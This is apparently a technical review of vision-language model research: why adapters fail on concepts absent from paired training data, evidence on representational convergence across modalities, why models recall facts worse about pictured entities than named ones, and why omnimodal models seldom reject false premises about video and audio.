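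The large model's mistakes show that a good deal of visual information did get through. It described one zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe", a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, and an umbrella as a kite. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) had reported a similar pattern in frozen vision and language models connected by a single linear layer. With BEIT, an encoder trained on images alone, captions named the right animal 13% of the time, compared with 59% for CLIP. But the wrong animals named with BEIT were about as closely related to the right ones as those named with CLIP.

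Probes showed that BEIT typically encodes fine categories less well than CLIP, so part of its trouble was a missing component. The encoders in Gideoni and colleagues' newer experiment did not have this problem, since they were accurate classifiers with "zebra" among their categories. When the researchers questioned LLaVA's language model after training, for example about a horse-like animal with black and white stripes, it still recognised the concepts left out of the paired data.

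That suggests the model could also reach the answer by describing the animal first and then working out its name from the description. *Finer* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 names fine-grained categories better from a written list of visual attributes than from a picture. It would be worth trying this in two calls on the models with missing concepts, as Ontalvilla and colleagues did for text rendered as images. It may not help much, however, if the description already calls the animal a giraffe.

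### When a linear map exists

Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure with some linear algebra. A linear map multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix, so if one input is four times another, its output must be four times the other's output. Take four concepts that one model represents by single numbers and another by pairs:

| Concept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
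| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

The analogy "A is to B as C is to D" holds in both models because B − A equals D − C. The difference is 1 in the first model and (1, 0) in the second. But no linear map takes the first model's vectors to the second's. D is four times A in the first model, so a linear map that sends A to its vector in the second model, (1, 1), must send D to 4 × (1, 1) = (4, 4). D's vector in the second model is actually (4, 2).

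Matching analogies are therefore not enough. A linear map from vectors v to vectors w exists exactly when every combination that cancels out among the v also cancels out among the w:

if a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … = 0, then a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … = 0

In the example, 4A − D is zero in the first model but (0, 2) in the second, so no linear map takes the first model to the second. A linear map in the other direction does exist, and it keeps only the first number of each pair. The second number represents information that only the second model encodes, such as the lighting in a photograph, which a map can drop but can't recover from the first model.

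To compare real models, Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts from a well-known set of word analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". For each analogy of the form "A is to B as C is to D", they computed B − A + C and checked whether D was among the ten nearest concepts. Text models succeeded more than 75% of the time and vision models less than 45%. They conclude that no linear map between the two kinds of model can preserve the concepts.

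This conclusion goes too far, for two reasons. Analogies that hold among words but fail among pictures rule out an exact map from words to pictures. An adapter maps pictures to words, and by the theorem, an exact map in that direction is ruled out only by relations that hold among pictures but fail among words. The accuracies don't show how many such relations there are. The analogy set also favours text, since people wrote it to test word vectors and it includes words that are hard to photograph, like "smartest" and "unreasonable".

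The second reason is that an exact map can exist and still be useless. ViT-B/16 produces vectors of 768 numbers, which leave room for 768 concepts with no combination that cancels out. The condition then holds automatically, and some matrix sends all 746 picture vectors exactly to their word vectors. Such a matrix would exist even if the words were shuffled, because it only memorises the pairs. The experiment with missing zebras is much better evidence than the theorem because it directly tests whether a map fitted to some concepts works for others.

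A second measurement compares how similar two concepts are in one model with how similar they are in the other. If these similarities match exactly for every pair of concepts, there is a linear map between the models that preserves all distances. In COCO, one pair of city photographs has a cosine similarity of 0.96, while their captions have a similarity of 0.44. For two pictures of small birds on branches, the similarity is 0.97 between the captions and −0.06 between the images. Gideoni and colleagues computed the typical size of such differences for several pairs of models, scaled so that the difference between two sibling text models is 1.

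| Models compared | Typical difference |
|---|---|
| Two sibling text models | 1.0 |
| Two sibling vision models | 1.3 |
| Vision model and text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image encoder and text encoder | 2.9 |
| Vision model and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| Text model and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

The paper emphasises that the gap between modalities is about three times the gap within one. But the last two rows also compare models within one modality, and those gaps are three times as large as the gap between modalities. CLIP's similarities probably fall in a different numerical range from those of the other models, which would raise this measure even if the models ranked all pairs in the same order. The measure therefore can't separate a difference between modalities from a difference between training methods. A mismatch in similarities also rules out only linear maps that preserve distances,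 and an adapter doesn't have to preserve them.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The theory also bears on the broader proposal in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that neural networks trained on different data, with different goals and even in different modalities, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and large enough models are supposed to recover the things that cast them.

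Their mathematical argument concerns models that learn which observations tend to occur together. In the ideal case, the similarity of two observations a and b in such a model is, up to a constant,

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability of meeting them close together. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and that each identifies the event completely. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for sentences, and so are the similarities.

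Their evidence is a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each of 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those images and captions were paired with each other. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, though the score reached only 0.16 out of 1.

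Real pictures and sentences don't carry the same information, and Huh and colleagues wrote that models can't converge on the same representation if their inputs carry fundamentally different information. Their more cautious claim is that alignment will rise only as far as the inputs' shared information and the models' capacity allow. They also expected translation between aligned modalities to be simple and easy to learn, and suggested that paired data might mainly help by making learning faster.

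The missing zebras are evidence against that last expectation, at least for the models tested, and against a strong version of the hypothesis, that models of different modalities become equivalent once they are large enough. Gideoni and colleagues accept that weaker versions, with partial alignment, are probably true. In the same analogy tests, larger vision models did somewhat better.

They also claim that the misalignment will persist at any scale because it comes from the data. A picture does contain details that its caption leaves out, and no adapter can recover the exact shade of green from the word "green". But this doesn't explain the failure on zebras, since the picture and the word both identify the animal. When the training pairs included zebras, an adapter of the same kind named the missing concepts 84% of the time. The information was therefore recoverable, but the first adapter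 hadn't learned how to map it. Experiments are needed to find out whether larger models can learn this mapping from fewer examples.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that several common measures of alignment between modalities rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider models score higher by chance, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best score. Gröger et al. corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of images and captions many times, recomputing the scores, and counting only alignment above what shuffling produced. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations, but agreement on nearest neighbours remained.

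In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even this agreement is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. As they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models within one modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Overlap between modalities stayed stable only when the neighbourhood was set to 1% of all items, so that it grew with the collection. Richer captions helped only up to about 100–250 words. The models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently, which is consistent with an adapter that turns a zebra into a striped giraffe.

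Some findings are more positive. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that models converge when they learn to predict the same environment, within limits set by their architecture. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 58 models and found that they converge towards the structure of language. Neither result implies that an adapter can translate a concept missing from its paired training data.

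### Thirty-seven vision encoders

Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the same misalignment causes several well-known failures of VLMs. To test this, they trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their vision encoders, and used the nearest-neighbour score to measure how well each encoder aligned with the language model. All the encoders had the same architecture, which avoids the distortions from width and depth that Gröger and colleagues describe.

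Better-aligned encoders tended to give better scores on four benchmarks of VLM failures: Winoground; BlindTest; a set of counting questions about altered pictures, such as a three-legged chicken; and MMVP, which asks about pairs of images that CLIP confuses. The correlation was close to zero on two visual reasoning benchmarks used as controls, Bongard (puzzles about sets of shapes) and OmniSpatial (spatial questions). The researchers argue that a generally better encoder would have helped on all six, and that the effect is therefore specific to alignment.

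That argument depends on whether the reasoning benchmarks, used as controls, could have shown a correlation. If all 37 models scored close to chance on them, no property of the encoder could correlate with their scores, however much it mattered. The choice of encoders is also a problem. Only 11 are standard models, and the other 26 are versions fine-tuned for other purposes, such as spotting deepfakes, watermarks and closed eyes. Such narrow training could damage an encoder's general abilities, lowering its alignment and its benchmark scores together. Plotting the 11 standard models separately would show whether the correlation holds without the fine-tuned ones.

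Training on captions could also produce the correlation by raising alignment and benchmark scores separately. Huh and colleagues had already found that CLIP, which is trained on captions, aligns unusually well with language models. Captions also cover far more named objects and scenes than a list of categories does, so training on them could raise benchmark scores for reasons other than alignment. And if Koepke and colleagues are right, the nearest-neighbour score measures agreement on broad categories, whereas several of these benchmarks depend on fine detail, such as whether two circles touch.

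Gideoni and colleagues created misalignment and saw a failure follow, but they acknowledge a main gap in their evidence: they have not shown that repairing misalignment removes the failures on these benchmarks. BlindTest scores have risen to about 97% for recent models, but this doesn't show that repair works, because nobody has reported whether alignment also improved. An earlier version of their paper, *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, adds that reasoning and examples in the prompt did not reduce existing failures.

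In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave models a short program that draws rectangles and trapeziums and asked how many of each it would draw. Vision-language models (VLMs) did well when given the finished picture, but when given only the code, they did no better than the text-only models they were built from. Singh and colleagues then trained a copy of a VLM to produce, from the code alone, the internal vectors that the original produced from the picture. This training did not include the answers, but the copy still improved at counting from code, even on drawings more complex than those in its training.

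Here, changing the representations did improve behaviour, but the change moved text vectors towards picture vectors and was tested on one artificial task. To test the VLM failures in an equivalent way, one could train an adapter to raise alignment without using any questions like those on the benchmarks, then check whether the benchmark scores rise.

### Which kind of gap this is

The zebra failure fits the "link" row in the list of four places where a model can fail. The vision model's features distinguish zebras from other animals, and the language model contains information about zebras, but nothing connects those features to that information. Whether this counts as a representation gap depends on what the hidden states contain after the image passes through the adapter.

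Gideoni and colleagues did not train probes on these hidden states, but we can guess the result from the small captioning model's design. Its linear adapter turns vectors of 768 numbers into vectors of the same length. Unless training happened to flatten the directions that distinguish zebras, a probe could recognise zebras in the adapter's output about as well as in the encoder's.

Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, did train such probes, on an ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B with a CLIP encoder. A linear probe on the last layer identified the category of ImageNet pictures 77.1% of the time. The model's own answers were right 22.8% of the time, or 47.6% with the best method of scoring the category names. The model was right 82.7% of the time for categories that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only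 3.0% of the time for those that appeared fewer than ten times. The CLIP encoder's own accuracy showed no such pattern. These results for rare concepts are much the same as the zebra experiment's results for missing ones.

The 77.1% figure is an average over all 1,000 categories, so it doesn't show that probes could identify the rare ones. The most useful addition would be a breakdown by category frequency. If probes identify rare categories as accurately as common ones, the model's hidden states separate the animals well, and the model lacks only the connection from each group to its name.

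As in the BlindTest and emotion comparisons, the probe also learned from labels that the model lacked. Here the hidden states record which kind of animal is in the picture, and the labels supply the missing link by teaching the probe that this kind is called "zebra".

The failure is therefore best described as a missing representation of the link between the components, which are themselves represented. Calling it a reasoning gap would imply that the language model has what it needs and misuses it. In the small captioning model, however, the language model was the same in both conditions and succeeded once it received vectors in a form it could use. Billa's mismatched-decoder account would place the fault in the decoder, and a different decoder might have worked, but a new adapter was enough. Zhang and colleagues similarly brought LLaVA to 85.7% on ImageNet by training only its adapter, using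 images labelled with their categories.

This supports a narrower claim than "the model has no representation of zebras". It also shows that we can't tell from the size of a fix whether a representation was missing or poorly used. A small adapter and some paired examples repair the failure, even though the connection between modalities may not have been in any hidden state before the repair.

LLaVA's 21.5% complicates this, because a link that is entirely missing should give a score near zero. The model may be guessing from context, for example by listing a toothbrush whenever it describes a bathroom. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by asking for only the main object, in at most eight tokens. Accuracy was still 19.6%, so guesses in long descriptions explain little of the original score.

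Another possibility is that some examples slipped through the filter. In an early run, the filter missed about 20 pairs with the spelling "tooth brush", and the model detected toothbrushes much more often as a result. The final models detected pizza far more often than any other concept, and the researchers could not establish why. With a stricter image filter, accuracy generally fell by about half. The researchers take this as a sign that examples had slipped through, but a stricter filter also removes pictures that only resemble the missing concept. If the model had learned to detect pizza from pictures of pies and flatbreads, removing those would lower its accuracy too.

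The remaining explanation is real transfer from structure the two modalities share. Even half of 21.5% is well above the small captioning model's 1.2%. But the two models differ in their language model, the tuning of that language model, their adapter and their training data, so size may not be the reason for the gap. Training models of several sizes on identical data, with the same strict filter, would show whether the score rises with size.

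Either explanation would change the classification. If the transfer is real, the link is partly present without any paired examples, and "unalignable" is too strong for these representations. If the score comes from leakage, a few stray examples were enough to build a link, which suggests that both components were ready and very little was missing between them.

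## Recalling facts about a pictured person or thing

The models trained without zebra pairs mostly failed to name the animal. Other models correctly name what is in a picture but fail to recall a fact they learned about it. Researchers often call a question such as "Where was the person in this photo born?" a two-hop question. The model has to identify the person from the picture, then recall the birthplace, which it learned mainly from text.

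*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduces PopVQA, a dataset of questions about celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, to separate the two steps. One question asks for the spouse of Robin Williams, identifying him either by name or by a photograph and the words "the subject of this image". When models got the photograph version of such family questions wrong, they often named the person in the picture, giving the result of the first step as the answer.

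### How much recall drops

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found that VLMs recall facts about a thing half as often when it is pictured instead of named. They tested seven VLMs on everyday objects, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits, asking each question once with the name and once with a picture. For a picture of a 5, the two versions might be "5 + 17 =" and "the digit in the image + 17 =".

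They kept a question for a given model only if the model could identify the thing in the picture, answered correctly when it had both the picture and the name, and failed when the picture was random pixels and the question gave no name. The last check removed questions the model could guess. On the remaining questions, the models scored 84.7% with the name and an uninformative picture, and 42.05% with the real picture and no name.

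These checks rule out an unrecognised picture or an unknown fact as the main cause. But they also favour the named version, because they keep only questions the model answered correctly when given the name. Cohen and colleagues checked only that the model recognised the picture, and found smaller drops. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 45.3% to 27.6%, and Qwen2-VL from 47.6% to 43.3%. A drop by half is therefore near the upper end of what studies have found.

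The largest drop was for the digits, from 98.7% to 31.3%. Adding 17 to a digit is not factual recall, so the difficulty does not seem to be limited to recalling facts.

### Comparing a model with its own backbone

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 VLMs with their backbones, the language models they were built on. The researchers took pictures from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write a factual question about each. The VLM first had to name the thing in the picture, and the researchers discarded the question if it got the name wrong, continuing until each model had answered 1,000 valid questions. The backbone answered the same questions with the name given in text.

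Eleven of the 14 VLMs scored lower than their backbones. LLaVA-MORE-8B dropped the most, from 41% to 23%. Four of the eleven dropped by only two to four points, and with 1,000 questions, part of that may be chance. Two Gemma 3 models showed no drop, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored four points higher than its backbone.

Training a VLM usually changes the language model's weights, so a VLM could also score lower because it has forgotten facts. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same VLM once with the name and once with the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B still scored almost 18 points lower with the picture, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

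### One question, layer by layer

Venhoff and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and the question of which country it is in. If the backbone receives the glacier's name in text, the small network in each early layer (the term f in the equation for hidden states) adds facts associated with the name, including "Argentina", at the name's positions. In the middle and later layers, attention carries the relevant fact to the final position, and the model answers "Argentina".

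With the photograph, the early layers receive patch vectors instead of a name. Their small networks learned to look up facts from words, and they add little useful information here. The middle layers then identify the Perito Moreno Glacier. The early layers are best at connecting that identity with Argentina, but they have already run, and the model runs each layer only once for each token it produces.

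Cohen and colleagues measured how late this can be in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers. They asked the model to identify a picture and, at one layer, replaced all the hidden states at the image positions with those from a different picture. When they did this at layer 14 or earlier, the model always identified the second picture, even if the first was a basketball player and the second a company logo. From about layer 20, it mostly identified the first. The identity the model gives therefore reaches the question's positions around the middle of the network or later, which leaves roughly a dozen layers for finding the fact.

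Venhoff and colleagues then looked for the layers that matter for recall. They added noise to the name or the picture, then used gradients to estimate how much restoring each layer's output would bring back the original answer. This approximates activation patching but takes less computation. In the backbones, the early layers mattered at the name's positions, and the middle-to-late layers mattered at the final position. In three LLaVA-type models, only the middle-to-late layers at the final position mattered. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or no recall, used both the early and the later layers. All these measurements came from correctly answered questions, so the LLaVA models sometimes reach the fact without the early lookup.

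Their probe results fit the same explanation. They trained a probe at each layer to identify which of 50 ImageNet categories a picture belonged to. In the LLaVA-type models, accuracy was poor in early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones, while in Gemma and Qwen it was high throughout.

However, these probes read the average hidden state over the question's positions, so they show when the identity reaches the question, which may be later than when it first becomes readable elsewhere in the model. Billa's probes could read the object category at LLaVA's image positions immediately after the adapter. The claim that the entity forms late is therefore too broad, because at least for common categories, much of the information is present from the start but reaches the question late.

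### Two repairs

If the LLaVA models lack the early lookup, supplying its results should help. For each model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the backbone answered correctly and the VLM did not. They ran the backbone on the name, saved the outputs of the small networks in its early layers, and inserted them into the same layers of the VLM. The VLM has no positions for the name, so they used gradients to choose the positions where the insertion would most favour the backbone's answer. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions.

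The inserted vectors, which the paper calls "entity representations", are the output of the lookup and probably already contain the fact. The experiment shows that the later layers can use "Argentina" if they receive it, but not that the VLM's own early layers would have found it if the glacier's identity had arrived sooner. The choice of position also relied on the backbone's answer, which was always correct on these questions, and this may explain part of the lead over random positions.

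The other repair needs no access to the model's internals. The VLM writes a short description of the picture, names the entity, summarises the facts it recalls about that entity, and then answers. Once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name enters at the first layer like any other text, and the early layers can retrieve facts about the glacier. The backbones also wrote out the facts they recalled before answering, which controls for the general benefit of reasoning.

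| Model | Backbone, direct | VLM, direct | Backbone, with reasoning | VLM, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

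Reasoning closed half the gap for LLaVA-1.5-13B and nearly all of it for the larger Pixtral, but it did not narrow the gap for LLaVA-MORE-8B. The Qwen result fits the timing account poorly. The probes detect the identity in this model's early layers, so writing out the name should add little. Yet reasoning raised the model's score by 15 points, three times its backbone's gain, and left it eight points ahead of the backbone. Describing the picture must also help in some other way, perhaps by bringing out visual clues to the answer.

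### Feeding late states back into early layers

A different repair, called back-patching, uses only the model's own hidden states. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) introduced it for two-step, text-only questions, such as one about the mother of an inventor whom the question doesn't name. The language model identified the intermediate person in its lower layers and the final answer in its upper ones. It seemed to fail on some questions because it identified the person after the layers that held the next fact. When the researchers copied a later hidden state into an earlier layer and resumed the computation from there, the model often answered correctly.

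In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) applied back-patching to images. They gave three VLMs matched text and image versions of five tasks: counting, arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, factual recall and the mood of a scene. For each version, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components.

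They then swapped parts of the circuits between versions. The parts that process the question and those that produce the answer were largely interchangeable, even though they consisted of different components. Swapping the parts that process the image or its text equivalent reduced performance to the level of random components. The difference between the modalities therefore lies at the image positions. Hidden states there became more similar to those for the matching text in later layers, after much of the information had already moved to the question.

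Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the model by running it once, saving the image states from a few later layers, and running it again with those states in place of the ones at earlier layers. Accuracy on the image versions rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between image and text. On 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points. These results are for the best combination of layers in a broad search, so some of the gain may come from selecting the highest-scoring combination.

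Factual recall benefited much less than that average suggests.

| Model | Named in text | Shown in picture | Gain from back-patching | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 points | 6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 points | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 points | 13% |

A gain of 0.3 points on 1,265 pictures is about four questions. Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the text versions as a control, because any gain there could not come from making the representations more like text. In factual recall, the control did better than the image version for more than half of the layer combinations in Qwen and Gemma. Extra computation could therefore explain those small gains.

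Much of the gap may have nothing to do with timing, so this result may be weaker evidence against the timing account than it looks. Nikankin and colleagues don't describe checking whether the models recognised the pictures, and if a model didn't, moving a hidden state can't supply the missing identity. Gemma-3-12B lost 14 points here but none in Venhoff and colleagues' comparison, which included that check.

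Venhoff and colleagues also tried back-patching, but it corrected only 13% of answers, slightly fewer than inserting the backbone's vectors at random did. However, in LLaVA-1.5-7B they copied layers 6–16 into layers 1–11. If the identity becomes usable only in the middle layers or later, many of the copied states came from too early in the network. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they copied states into layers 13–23, which are probably past much of the early lookup.

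### Why the best layer can mislead

Researchers often train probes at every layer and report the highest accuracy. For a question with two steps, this can hide the fault. Let p(l) be a probe's accuracy at layer l for the identity of the pictured thing, and let k be the last layer that can look up facts about it. Then

best-layer score = the highest p(l) over all layers

score relevant to recall = the highest p(l) over layers up to k

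Probes on the question's positions would score high at the best layer for both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but at the relevant layers they would score low for LLaVA and high for Qwen. Reporting only the best-layer scores would make both models appear to represent the entity, and would wrongly suggest that LLaVA fails at reasoning. Its failure is a representation gap at the layers where the identity is needed, even though later layers contain it.

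A layer from which an answer can be read may also have no influence on the model's output. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that three VLMs encoded answers in their middle layers that they did not give, and that patching those layers did not make the models give them. The depth at which the answers were most readable varied from about one third to two thirds of the way through the model. Reporting accuracy at every layer, for stated token positions, would at least show where the identity becomes readable.

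### Late, weak or differently encoded

A hidden state derived from a picture may also differ in strength or form from one derived from a name. If lateness were the only problem, models should lose less recall for entities they can identify early. Cohen and colleagues tested this in two versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B by freezing the image states from an early layer up to layer 20, so that the model had to identify the pictured entity without refining those states further. They then compared the entities it could still identify with those it could not.

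| Encoder | Identified | Recall from name | Recall from picture | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 points |
| CLIP | late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 points |
| SigLIP | early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 points |
| SigLIP | late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 points |

The drop was no smaller for the early group, but these entities were also better known, so there was more recall to lose. As a share of recall from the name, the early group lost 41% with CLIP and 44% with SigLIP, compared with 45% and 50% for the late group. Early identification may help a little, but it doesn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is available at the image positions but doesn't reach the question early enough.

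Another possibility is that the identity is available but not in a form the early layers can use. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image states with a large collection of hidden states for caption words, taken from several layers. The nearest words described the image patch in 68% of cases, averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers studied. Even as they entered the language model, image states most resembled text from its middle layers, often layers 8–16. On this account, image states arrive in a form that the language model normally produces only after its early layers have processed a word, so the early lookup may not work on them.

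That would explain why the early layers contribute so little, but Krojer and colleagues did not test how these similarities affect answers. Their descriptions also concern what is visible in a patch, such as a tower with clocks, and a model needs more than "tower" to recall who built it.

Studies disagree about whether image states become more like text as they pass through the layers. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), features a sparse autoencoder learned from text described image states well only in the middle-to-late layers of a Gemma model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found this in Gemma but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where image states did not converge on the text features at any depth. LLaVA-MORE-8B, which lost the most recall, is built on that Llama model, so its image states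 may never become text-like, rather than becoming so too late.

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) found that image states in the small model PaliGemma-3B changed little through most of its layers. Putting states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 barely altered the output. They take this as proof that the representations hardly change, but it could also mean the last layers make little use of the image positions, as in the shape-counting network.

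A picture of a written word passes through the same encoder and adapter as a photograph, which makes it a useful comparison. When *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced one word in a question with a photograph of the thing it names, scores fell by 13.5 points. The drop was much smaller when the picture showed the written word, so passing through the encoder and adapter does not by itself cause most of the loss. *TokenSwap* attributes the rest to recognising natural images, though a written word may also produce hidden states closer to those of text. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, the text states closest to those from a picture of writing were for the exact words it showed.

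The signal that identifies the pictured person or thing may also simply be weak. Ashok and colleagues compared successful and failed recall in a LLaVA model. In failures, the chosen answer gained probability in later layers than in successes and had a lower final probability. The hidden states were also less similar to those from runs that included the name as well. Either late identification or a weak identity signal would produce this pattern.

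There is good evidence that in LLaVA-type models the identity of the pictured person or thing reaches the question late. This delay does not fully explain the lost recall, because early identification helps little and back-patching has recovered few facts. A direct test would compare two states inserted at the same early layer: the model's state for the written name before any facts have been added, and its late state for the picture. If timing is the only problem, both should restore recall about equally. If only the name's state works, the picture's state is too weak or has the wrong form.

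### What has changed in newer models

Current VLMs often reason at length before they answer, so they can name the entity in words without a special prompt. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied four such models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. For these models, the main obstacle is now the first step, identifying the entity. Misidentified entities accounted for 76.3% of their errors, and the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly once they had the name.

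Some of these misidentifications occur because the model fails to use knowledge it has. Min and colleagues took questions where a model recognised the picture in some attempts but not others, and inserted a sentence into its reasoning just before its first wrong guess. Inserting a distinctive detail, such as the keys that mark a figure as Saint Peter, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description of the picture. This comparison favours the details, because the researchers kept only details that let another model name the entity without seeing the picture.

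The gap in recall also persists. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of 500 difficult questions. The model scored 6% and 11% from photographs, and 8% and 14% when the question named the entity. Since it scored so low even when given the name, most of its failures on these questions come from facts it doesn't know or can't retrieve from a name.

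## Questions that contradict the video or the soundtrack

In the tests described so far, the questions were accurate. A question can also make a false claim about the picture or the sound, and to notice this reliably, a model has to compare the text with its other inputs. Nguyen and colleagues, whose maroon shirt questions were an earlier example of output failures, conclude that omnimodal models often register such contradictions in their hidden states but fail to act on them. Their behavioural results are clear, but the wording of the questions is a simpler explanation for much of the evidence from hidden states.

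### Five hundred film clips

The researchers chose 500 film scenes of one to five minutes. Other models described each scene in ten-second steps, and Qwen3.5-27B turned the descriptions into four questions per scene, two about something visible and two about something audible. Within each pair, one question has a true premise and the other has the same premise with one detail changed. The researchers checked all 2,000 questions against the clips and corrected 63.

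In one scene, a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt. The true version of the question mentions the maroon shirt and asks for the colour of a woman's dress. The false version changes only the shirt's colour, to blue. Both versions offer four colours as answers, plus one option for rejecting a wrong visual detail and another for rejecting a wrong audio detail. The right answer is "red" for the true version and "visual detail incorrect" for the false one. In the matching pair about sound, the false version replaces a delicate string melody with a loud drumbeat.

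| Model | True premise answered, vision | True premise answered, sound | False premise rejected, vision | False premise rejected, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 71.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6% | 54.2% | 9.0% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4% | 69.0% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8% | 66.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% | 46.6% | 72.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 53.8% | 94.0% | 48.6% |

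The seven open models other than Qwen3-Omni seldom rejected false premises, and they rejected at most 6.6% of those about sound. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected far more, but they also rejected many true premises, which lowered their scores on ordinary questions. Rejection rates also depended on the order of the answer options. The rejection options came last in these results. When the researchers shuffled all six options, Qwen3-Omni's rejections of false visual premises fell from 72.8% to 43.5%, while Video-SALMONN-2's rejections of false audio premises rose from 0% to 15.9%.

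A model that answers "red" to the false version has still named the dress's colour correctly. Similarly, when psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. A low rejection rate could therefore mean that a model passes over the wrong detail to answer the rest of the question. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by also asking the models directly whether the description was accurate.

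### Rejecting more without telling true from false

In this version, the models had to answer only "true" or "false". In another, they also had to explain their answer in one or two sentences. The results for visual premises show how much a prompt's wording can change a model's tendency to reject a premise.

| Model | Prompt | True premises rejected | False premises rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
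| Qwen2.5-Omni | True or false | 4.6% | 5.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | With explanation | 82.4% | 92.2% | 9.8 |
| OmniVinci | True or false | 23.4% | 32.0% | 8.6 |
| OmniVinci | With explanation | 77.6% | 86.8% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | True or false | 36.6% | 57.8% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | With explanation | 76.6% | 90.6% | 14.0 |

When asked for an explanation, Qwen2.5-Omni went from accepting almost every premise to rejecting almost every premise. Its rejection rate for false premises therefore rose from 6% to 92% without showing better detection. A better measure of detection is the difference between a model's rejection rates for false and true premises, which never exceeded 10 points for the seven models that seldom reject. The prompt may have contributed to these small differences, since it also asked whether the scene described actually appears, and a scene with one wrong detail mostly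 does appear.

Clip length explains little of the models' failure to reject false visual premises. Cutting each clip down to the part containing the answer raised the rejection rate by at most 4.8 points. Interference from the soundtrack isn't a general explanation either. Removing the soundtrack raised the rate by 5 to 6 points in three models, but in the others it rose by 2 points or less, or fell.

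### Clues in the wording

If the models hardly distinguish true premises from false ones when asked, the evidence that they detect the difference internally must come from the probes. The probes classified each premise as true or false from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. Excluding one model discussed below, their highest accuracies were 86.0% for vision and 78.8% for sound.

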